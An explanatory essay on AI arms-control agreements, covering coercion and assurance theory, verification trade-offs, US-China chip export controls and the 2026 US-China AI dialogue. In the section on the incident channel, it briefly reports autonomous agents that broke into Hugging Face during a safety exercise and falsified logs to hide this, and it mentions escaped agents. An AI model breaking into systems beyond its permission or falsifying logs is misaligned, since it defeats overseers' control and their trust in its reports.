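# Negotiated agreements on advanced AI and the role of coercion and verification

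## How threats, promises and inspections make or break a deal

In negotiated agreements on advanced AI, states accept limits on the most capable AI systems, or on the means of building them, on condition that their rivals do the same. The idea comes from arms control, in which potential enemies agree to give up weapons that each would otherwise build. A joint limit is more attractive than a unilateral one because a government that holds back only its own companies may hand the lead to a foreign programme, and its rival has the same worry.

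Rivals have reached agreements before on strategic arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and, more loosely, greenhouse gases. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), lists these as precedents for a pause in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Gan's discussion of AI itself, written in November 2026, draws on proposals. Whether a proposal could become a lasting deal depends on questions that scholars of war and nuclear weapons were debating long before anyone considered counting AI chips.

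### What an agreement could limit

States could cap the number of chips a country holds, which would limit its compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. They could cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). They could forbid certain research, such as work on methods that get more capability out of the same hardware. Or they could restrict only deployment, meaning which finished systems anyone may put to use. The choice matters because a limit on deployment does not reduce the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan separates that danger from the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month.

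Chips are easier to count than research ideas or trained models, mostly because they are physical objects. Each chip has a maker and a seller, nobody can copy it like a file, and a large number of chips need a building and a great deal of electricity. A research idea can cross a border in conversation, and a trained model is a file. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors have always relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has an equivalent for the behaviour of an AI system, and researchers who study the inner workings of networks cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept. Counting chips would again give inspectors something they know how to measure. Under the proposal known as Plan A, the United States and China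 would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

Counting chips has limits, though. A developer serves its customers, trains stronger models and does safety research on the same chips, so a rival can infer from a declared stock how fast the developer could advance, but little about whether it is advancing. A state may also keep some chips off the books for a covert AI project. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI, being digital, advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. If better methods let a small cluster do what once took a large one, an older cap on chips will permit more than its drafters intended.

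Gan assumes that installed compute keeps growing during a pause. This growth would speed up a breakout, which is a secret or open dash from compliance to the forbidden capability. It would therefore shorten the response window, the time in which the other side can still act before the violation becomes decisive.

### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

In *The Art of Commitment*, the strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done, from compellence, a threat or pressure meant to make someone change or stop what they are already doing. Most later writing on threats adopts this distinction. The two differ in who has to act. To deter you, I can park my car across your path and sit still, leaving you to decide whether to collide. To compel you to get out of my way, I have to drive at you fast enough that only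 you can prevent the crash.

A deterrent threat can be enormous without hurting the side that makes it, because nobody carries it out if it works. Compellence usually means applying the pain first and keeping it up until the other side gives way, so the coercer must also be able to bear it for that long. Schelling's example is from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Truman withheld supplies instead of using force. He told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the French, who depended on those supplies, gave way.

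An AI agreement would need both compellence, to bring a reluctant state to the table while its laboratories are running, and deterrence, to keep it from breaking the agreement once signed. A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project starts as deterrence but becomes compellence once the project is under way. Schelling describes how a state can erode deterrence by testing a commitment with a violation too small to punish, then calling it an accident if anyone objects and enlarging it if nobody does. Numerical limits, such as a cap on training runs, invite this tactic because a state can exceed them in small steps, none of which looks worth a crisis.

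Threats often fail. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the count, and that stronger states have got what they demanded in only 36 per cent of attempts at compellence. The usual explanation for failure is that the target thought the threat was a bluff or thought it could bear the pain. Pauly adds a third possibility, that the target believed the threat but expected to suffer even if it complied. Schelling made the same point earlier in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, arguing that violence can coerce only if it is "avoidable by accommodation". The target therefore needs assurance, a credible promise that if it complies, the pressure will end and no harm will follow.

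Making a threat more believable can make the target less likely to give in, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target would lose 20 by giving up a programme and 30 by being punished. If it puts the chance of punishment at 0.9 when it defies and 0.1 when it complies, complying spares it an expected loss of 24, which is more than the 20 it gives up. The coercer then builds up forces and sanctions until punishment for defiance is certain. The same build-up convinces the target that the coercer means to hurt it anyway, so it raises its estimate of the chance of punishment after compliance to 0.4. Complying now spares it an expected loss of only 18, which is less than the 20 it gives up, so it defies.

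He finds three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after it complies. The coercer often has several demands, so after one is met, the others remain as pretexts for punishment. There may be several coercers, and a deal with one does not bind the rest. A concession can also reveal something the coercer did not know and so lead to a new threat. Coercers can address these problems by tying each punishment to one demand, controlling spoilers (those who gain from a deal's failure and can help cause it), and showing the target how much they already know, so that it loses nothing more by confessing.

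The low success rates of threats do not by themselves show that assurances matter, because states may mostly threaten targets that have strong reasons to resist. The rates would then be low however good the assurances were. Pauly's better evidence is a close study of bargaining with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programmes, which traces what the targets feared and when they yielded. He does not claim that an assurance has to be perfect. Conceding always carries some risk, and a target will accept more risk to avoid a harsher punishment.

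Pauly thinks scholars overlooked the problem partly because the standard bargaining model made assurance look automatic. In that model, punishment also harms the coercer, so the coercer seems to have no reason to punish a target that has already given in. The same model also provides the best account of why promises fail between states that understand each other perfectly.

### Why a bargain exists, and why one side may fight anyway

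In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) began by asking why wars happen even though they destroy things that both sides value. Whatever settlement the fighting ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand.

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a conflict with probability 0.6, and conflict costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A does better than fighting with any share above 50. B does better with any share above 30, which means any split in which A takes less than 70. So every split that gives A between 50 and 70 beats fighting for both of them. (Fearon's own illustration has even odds, $100 to divide and a cost of $20 each, so that neither side should accept less than $30.)

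Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. Its width is the sum of these costs, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. The result rests on three fairly weak assumptions: A has some true chance of winning, even if the states disagree about it; the leaders are not risk-seeking; and the states can divide the prize or even out the shares with money and concessions elsewhere.

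One of Fearon's two main explanations for why states fight is private information. If A and B are each certain of victory, each values war at 90 and no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could in principle share what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other knows it. In 1904 the Russians thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it struck at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a simple announcement, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plan. Rivals in AI could easily face the same problem, with each guessing at what the other's laboratories can do and neither willing to disclose its own capabilities.

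The other answer is the commitment problem. Even without any misunderstanding, a deal both sides would prefer can fail because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. In the earlier example, A and B might both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 before they divide anything. After the rise, A could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting and would accept no less, so B could expect at most 20. B can get 30 by fighting today. Both would prefer a lasting split of 60 to 40 to war, and A would promise it, but nothing would hold A to the promise once it was stronger. B knows this, so it attacks now unless A can find a way to bind itself.

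Giving B concessions in advance may not prevent war. Fearon works through a version in which the prize yields a benefit in every period and A can let B have all of it while B is still strong. Suppose each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so that owning the prize forever is worth ten periods of it, and each side loses one period's worth by going to war. Fighting at once gives B 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If B instead accepts the whole prize for one period, it gets 1, and A can leave it nothing afterwards because B's expected gain from war has fallen to 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. B therefore fights at once. In general, B attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on the next period, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise, and c_B is B's loss from war, measured in periods of the prize.

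Here B fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, whether or not it expects an invasion. Fearon explains part of the outbreak of war in 1914 this way. German and Austrian leaders saw Russian power growing, and a Russian promise of later restraint in the Balkans would have been pointless because it was clearly unenforceable. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war. Powell (2006) later traced this and the other commitment problems Fearon had described to large, rapid shifts in power.

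In Fearon's model, the rising state may want to give up or limit the source of its new strength to avoid an attack. If a training run would lift A from 0.6 to 0.9, a reliable cap on training removes B's reason to strike, which benefits both states. Whether this applies to AI depends on how far and how fast advanced AI would shift the balance of power. If the shift would be slow, or if the follower could copy the leader's advances within months, B has much less incentive to attack, and this particular argument for a treaty is much weaker.

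### What inspectors learn besides compliance

A cap on A's training helps solve the commitment problem only if B can verify that A is keeping it, and verification is difficult in its own way.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) apply Fearon's question about war to weapons. Arming is expensive too, so rivals should be able to agree on whatever an arms race would have got them and save the money, but they almost never do. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole reason, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Their explanation is that inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also shows a rival how it might attack the base.

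A workable deal therefore has to meet two requirements at once. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating does not pay. In their model a secret effort succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount for delay, the state keeps to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where S is the most the deal can offer it over having no deal, G is its gain from getting the weapon and k is the cost of trying. Let S be 20, λ be 0.1 and k be negligible. If the weapon is worth 50 to the cheat, inspectors need to catch about 17 per cent of attempts in each period. If it is worth 100, they need to catch 44 per cent. The bigger the prize for cheating, the more intrusive the inspections, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than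 a limit of zero.

The second requirement, unlike the first, favors less openness. Inspections must not give the inspecting side so much military advantage that it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if proving compliance takes more openness than is safe. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could open itself up enough for every violation to be detected.

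The main example is Iraq between the Gulf War and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. But the United States was also supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites relevant to both weapons work and Saddam's security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss the danger to the regime of granting the inspectors' latest request.

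Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspectors, and the war would not have happened. That conclusion seems too strong. Iraq meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the US government wanted Saddam gone and might have found other grounds for war. The evidence on why Saddam turned inspectors away is much firmer. It also fits Pauly's account, since a ruler whose enemy is trying to depose him has little reason to think full compliance would end the pressure.

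According to the paper, the arms races it studies, in Iraq, between the world wars and in the Cold War, make up almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. This figure measures the size of those races, not how much of the spending better inspection arrangements would have prevented.

The simplest agreements that avoid the problem are those whose limits a rival can check from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted large warships, which ordinary spying could track because they took years to build, mostly in the open. The same powers failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, because a factory for civilian planes could switch to making bombers and because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks had run. Satellites later made it possible to check missile silos from outside too, and the first Soviet-American agreement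 on strategic arms followed. When outside observation falls short, the parties can narrow what inspectors see. In 1987, American and Soviet negotiators did this with a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. In theory, a neutral inspectorate that reports only "complying" or "not complying" would also limit what each side learns, but only if neither side could infiltrate it, a condition the UN team in Iraq did not meet.

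A deal is also easier to reach when few other secrets are kept near whatever it limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. The material is produced in a few large plants, while the bombs could be assembled on any of a great many military bases, all of which hold many other things a state would rather keep secret.

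By this standard, counting chips in declared data centres looks fairly safe, because an inspector can do much of it without learning what the machines are computing. Auditing training runs is harder. The same building may hold a company's trade secrets and a military customer's work, and someone who can confirm that a run is within the limit may also be able to learn how the developer achieves its results. Open research, another of Plan A's terms, goes further and discloses the results themselves. Searching for undeclared clusters could take inspectors onto military bases, where Iran did not agree to monitoring in its nuclear deal.

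Coe and Vaynman mention another solution in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have needed to tell a lorry from a military transport, but those countries would have lost the use of motor vehicles. A halt to all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would simplify inspection in the same way, but civilians would lose whatever benefits the resulting systems would have brought.

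## The United States and China, from chip controls to an AI dialogue

A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival without the rival's consent, but it needs that consent to count the chips the rival already has. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China through export controls, a state's rules on which goods and technology its companies may sell abroad, and to whom. China responded with controls on minerals that American manufacturers need, and by 2025 each government was easing some of its controls in exchange for the other doing the same. In September 2026 they also agreed to talk about the dangers of AI. If they ever negotiate limits on advanced AI, easing the chip controls would be an obvious concession for Washington to offer, so what it has used them for until now matters.

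### Controls without a demand

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The rule also applied to foreign factories that relied on American technology. Most of the affected chips came from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use. At first the rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of passing data to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the data connection without reducing computing speed. In October 2023 the department dropped the test of data speed, which brought those chips under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 15 per cent as many operations per second as its H100 but has plenty of memory, so it is still useful for running finished models.

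American officials did not tell China what it could do to end the controls. They said the chips would help China's armed forces, and in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had argued for keeping as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Washington wanted to keep the capability out of China's reach whatever China did, so the controls were not compellence in Schelling's sense.

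In December 2024, after the Biden administration had widened the chip controls again, China made its strongest early reply by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. How much such a ban hurts depends on who else sells the mineral. According to the US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, so American buyers can find antimony elsewhere but have almost no other source of gallium.

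### Chips for magnets

The bargaining itself began in April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Tariffs between the United States and China climbed above 100 per cent, and China put export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. The same month, Washington stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China by requiring a licence for that chip too, so each country had cut the other off from goods it could not quickly replace.

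The Geneva talks in May dealt mainly with tariffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on those talks describes lower Chinese tariffs, an end to retaliation and an American baseline tariff that stayed in place. Rare earths continued to arrive slowly, and Washington withheld chip-design software from Chinese firms. The two sides met again in London in June. In July the US government told Nvidia it would license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chips in its deal over Chinese magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 in its bargaining in Geneva and London.

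Both men were explaining a decision already made, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, so their statements do not prove that the United States allowed the chip sales in return for magnets. In August Nvidia also agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales, a condition unrelated to magnets. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying it, so Beijing did not act as though it had won a concession.

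Trump had by then extended the pause on higher tariffs until 10 November, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of that August. But at the end of September the Commerce Department expanded its blacklist to include companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, which brought thousands of affiliates under export controls. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and imposed new ones on industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

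According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of 1 November, China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, end its retaliation against American chip companies and halt the flow of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that, in return, the United States kept the higher tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026, delayed the rule on affiliates to the same date and shelved trade measures against Chinese shipbuilding.

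Washington traded away an export control in Busan, at least for a year, under pressure from China. The Chinese measures were ordinary compellence. China was already causing harm, it specifically wanted new American restrictions withdrawn, and it could stop once they were. The Straits Times says that China's export controls "helped pressure Washington to back down" in the trade war of 2025. The American chip controls had by then been in force for three years without producing a comparable Chinese concession on AI.

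### The H200, and a summit that left chips out

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 does more than six times as many operations per second as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing H200 licences by default and began judging applications case by case. China made no public concession in return, so Washington had found a way to earn money from the export control without using it to get anything from Beijing.

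Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm goods on top of earlier soybean promises, and renewed access for American beef. China would also address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The two leaders created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment. The list does not include AI or chips. However, The Next Web reported that Trump told journalists on the flight home that he had discussed AI guardrails and the H200.

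An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, reads the phrase about non-sensitive goods as a sign that the governments had agreed to leave out advanced chips, AI, military technology and export controls themselves. It also notes that China's main account of the summit did not name rare earths, although the Americans had put them in writing. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, is more hopeful and argues that the summit helped the two governments treat AI more pragmatically. The official talks that followed within four months give this view some support, but the published deal contains no commitments on AI.

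Those talks were the first between the two governments devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent led the new talks for the United States. Only days before, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). He wanted to win the race and to have a way to call China if something went wrong. These aims are compatible, but setting up a way to call requires much less of China than a limit on AI would.

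### What the governments agreed in September 2026

Xi came to Washington on 24 September, and the White House published the results late the next day. The two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to the passage quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The next exchange was to take place by November 2026. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about SI incidents.

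The White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The governments set no date for opening the channel, and neither accepted a limit on training, chips or deployment.

China has welcomed the same arrangement as a route to global governance of AI, which Washington has ruled out in advance. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that on 28 September China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global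 governance", Stan reports. Guo also called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to the term "super intelligence".

The incident channel is the more concrete half of the agreement, but setting it up would take considerable work. It might carry reports of incidents like a recent one in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who spoke to Voice of America, thinks a likely trigger is an agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. He says each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree how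 serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. But a government whose hospitals have just shut down may be unable to tell which kind it is facing, and a state that attacked on purpose would have reason to report an accident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in the newsletter logogram, proposes a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. The channel would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, and the two governments would use it routinely between emergencies so that it works when needed.

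Even when an alert is voluntary, a government warning a rival that an agent has escaped may have to reveal what the agent can do and which defences it got past. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with weapons inspections. Triolo makes the related point that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American group that promotes ties between the two countries. In his prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement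 in command. He spoke of the alert channel as already agreed. In the speech, which the Treasury released, he also said the American objective was "to de-risk, not to decouple", as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rules restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power they could not import. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Outsiders cannot easily check this complaint because the White House left chips out of its published account of the May summit.

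Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These two limits differ, since a missile-defence system that fires by itself breaks the first but may be acceptable under the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as wanting to ensure "that AI remains under human control", which is broader than either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. It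 extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump added at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Perhaps he distinguishes guardrails between two leaders from regulation by an international body. If so, a bilateral deal remains possible, though not the UN-led agreement that Beijing says it wants.

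It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met by its November deadline. The two leaders discussed AI, but the reports of what Trump and Bessent said on 20 November do not mention a separate session of officials, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the incident channel.

There was clearer evidence by early December that the trade truce was in trouble. In September, Bessent had extended it from 10 November to 10 January 2027 while the governments explored a larger deal. On 9 November China extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls to 10 January, and on 24 November it extended its pause on the minerals ban to 27 January. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export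 of critical minerals* (2026). The leaders are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The same few officials handle the truce and the AI dialogue, and Bessent negotiated the two together in September, though an AI dialogue does not legally depend on a tariff truce.

### Leverage, denial or trade

Little public evidence suggests that Washington used the chip controls as leverage for an AI deal. If it had, it would have told Beijing, at least privately, which limits on AI would bring relief, and it would have saved its best concessions for that purpose. None of the published bargains since 2022 ties chips to a limit on AI. China agreed to the dialogue in September without any announced relief on chips, so Washington did not need the controls to get that far. When Washington tightened them in November, days before a summit at which it hoped to advance the dialogue, it did not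 name any step on AI that China could take to reverse the decision. Washington may have made private demands, but the pressure could work only if China knew what they were, and China's public complaint was that Washington had broken its word.

An aim of lasting denial fits the period from 2022 to 2024 well, because officials closed each gap that Nvidia found. It also fits the November rules, which could hamper China's efforts to catch up if Washington fully enforces them, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times. Smuggling weakens any policy of denial, and so does selling the H20 and then a much faster chip. A supporter of those sales could answer that they serve the same end, because China will develop its own chips more slowly if it can buy older American ones. Trump made a version of this argument on 20 November, when he said he wanted China to have only "older chips". He said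 he would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

The view that Washington treated the controls as something to trade for commercial gain best explains its decisions in 2025. Officials said it allowed sales of the H20 in exchange for magnets. It delayed the rule on affiliates for a year in exchange for a package that included rare earths, and allowed sales of the H200 in exchange for a share of the revenue, which China did not have to grant. But this view cannot explain the new rules of November 2026, which put a trade truce at risk for no commercial gain that anyone has identified.

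Together, the decisions seem to deny China the newest chips while allowing trade in older ones. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. That limit moves up as Nvidia's products improve, and it depends on which advisers the president listens to. KJZZ reports that Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China and that Bessent has taken a harder view. On 23 November Trump helped to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a vocal opponent of strict controls who had resigned earlier that month. Nvidia could gain if an AI deal let its chips into China, or if a deal that kept them out failed.

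The United States could still use the controls as leverage for an AI agreement, but probably not indefinitely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values access to the best American chips at 50, because its own are years behind, and values avoiding limits on its AI training at 30. It would accept the limits in exchange for the chips. Once its own chips have improved enough that access is worth only 20, it would turn down the same offer. An American government that wants an AI deal should therefore make the offer early, while a Chinese government that expects to catch up should wait.

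Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese orders for the H200 were scarce because China was building its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the gap, China would still benefit a lot from the best chips. But the scarce orders suggest that Beijing does not value the H200 much as a concession, either because it wants something better or because it would rather protect its own chipmakers.

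### What each side could promise to lift

Pauly's account of assurance suggests that China would have to believe that accepting limits on AI would bring relief from chip controls, and that the relief would last. This is a harder test than whether the chips are valuable. American officials control chip exports mostly through licences and departmental rules, which they can change in weeks. They blocked the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July, opened the way to the H200 in December and curtailed remote access the following November. Binding the next president would take an act of Congress or a treaty. Even within one administration, China faces a version of Pauly's problem of several coercers, because the Commerce Department issues new rules while the Treasury prepares a summit.

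China's easing of its export controls is no firmer. The White House said in November 2025 that China would effectively eliminate its mineral controls, but China only suspended them, and it now extends some of the suspensions two months at a time. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that general licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remain. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek-language report on the White House's terms, the two sides were still working in September 2026 on the rare-earth shortages that China had promised in May to address.

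The goods also differ in how long they last. A chip keeps working for years after delivery, while a manufacturer uses up a shipment of gallium and needs another. If the United States sold China a large stock of chips in exchange for limits on training, it could not take them back if China broke the limits. China, by contrast, could stop the next shipment of minerals within days. The United States could narrow this gap by delivering chips in instalments, or by letting Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, since an American rule can end a rental at any time. The November rules restricted such rentals, which would be the easiest kind of access to offer and withdraw.

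American sceptics focus on whether China keeps its commitments. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer urged Beijing in early November to take "concrete actions to fully implement its past commitments" on farm purchases and minerals, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

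This scepticism applies only partly to AI. American officials can tell whether China keeps its promises to buy farm goods because customs officers weigh shipments such as soybeans. China's shortfall on other farm goods is therefore some evidence about its willingness to comply, but it was visible within months and did the United States little harm. A hidden training run might go undetected and be much more harmful. Chinese officials have a similar complaint. On the same call, they told Greer that they were concerned about American restrictions on trade, and two weeks later the new rules on data centres confirmed the concern.

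### Talking first

Several American specialists would therefore rather keep the dialogue separate from the bargaining. A Brookings essay argues that technical experts from both governments should meet regularly to share research on the risks of advanced models, without either side giving something up in return for action by the other. Red lines and restrictions on release might follow once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust, and any talks on export controls would run separately. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who also spoke to Voice of America, thinks the realistic goal for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

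Excluding chip controls from the AI dialogue protects it from disputes over export licences. It also removes the most valuable concession the United States could offer in exchange for a real limit on AI, so at some point the two tracks would have to meet. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent has named subjects that might bring them closer, including how to handle uncontrollable autonomous agents and how to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from gaining the ability to make cyber and biological weapons. The two governments share an interest in these subjects, and neither has to give up its place in the AI race to act on them.

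Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A limit agreed now would keep China in second place, while one agreed after China caught up would leave the United States without its lead. McGuire still thinks the dialogue is worth having, because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

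## The missile treaty of 1987, when deployment and talks ran together

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union, also wary rivals, agreed on a limit for one class of nuclear missile. In December 1979 NATO, the American-led military alliance, announced that it would station 572 new missiles in Western Europe and, in the same statement, offered to negotiate over them. Eight years later the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Historians and former officials still disagree about how much the new missiles contributed to the treaty.

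### One announcement, two tracks

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was replacing old single-warhead missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could hit any target in Western Europe. It could not reach the American mainland, and this worried the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. NATO had no similar missile. If the Soviet Union attacked only Europe, an American president might have to choose between doing little and firing missiles from the United States, which would invite a strike on American cities.

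Soviet leaders may not have thought much about how Europe would react to the SS-20. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites a former party official who said that a few party secretaries and the defence minister chose the missile without expert advice, while the missile factories pushed for it.

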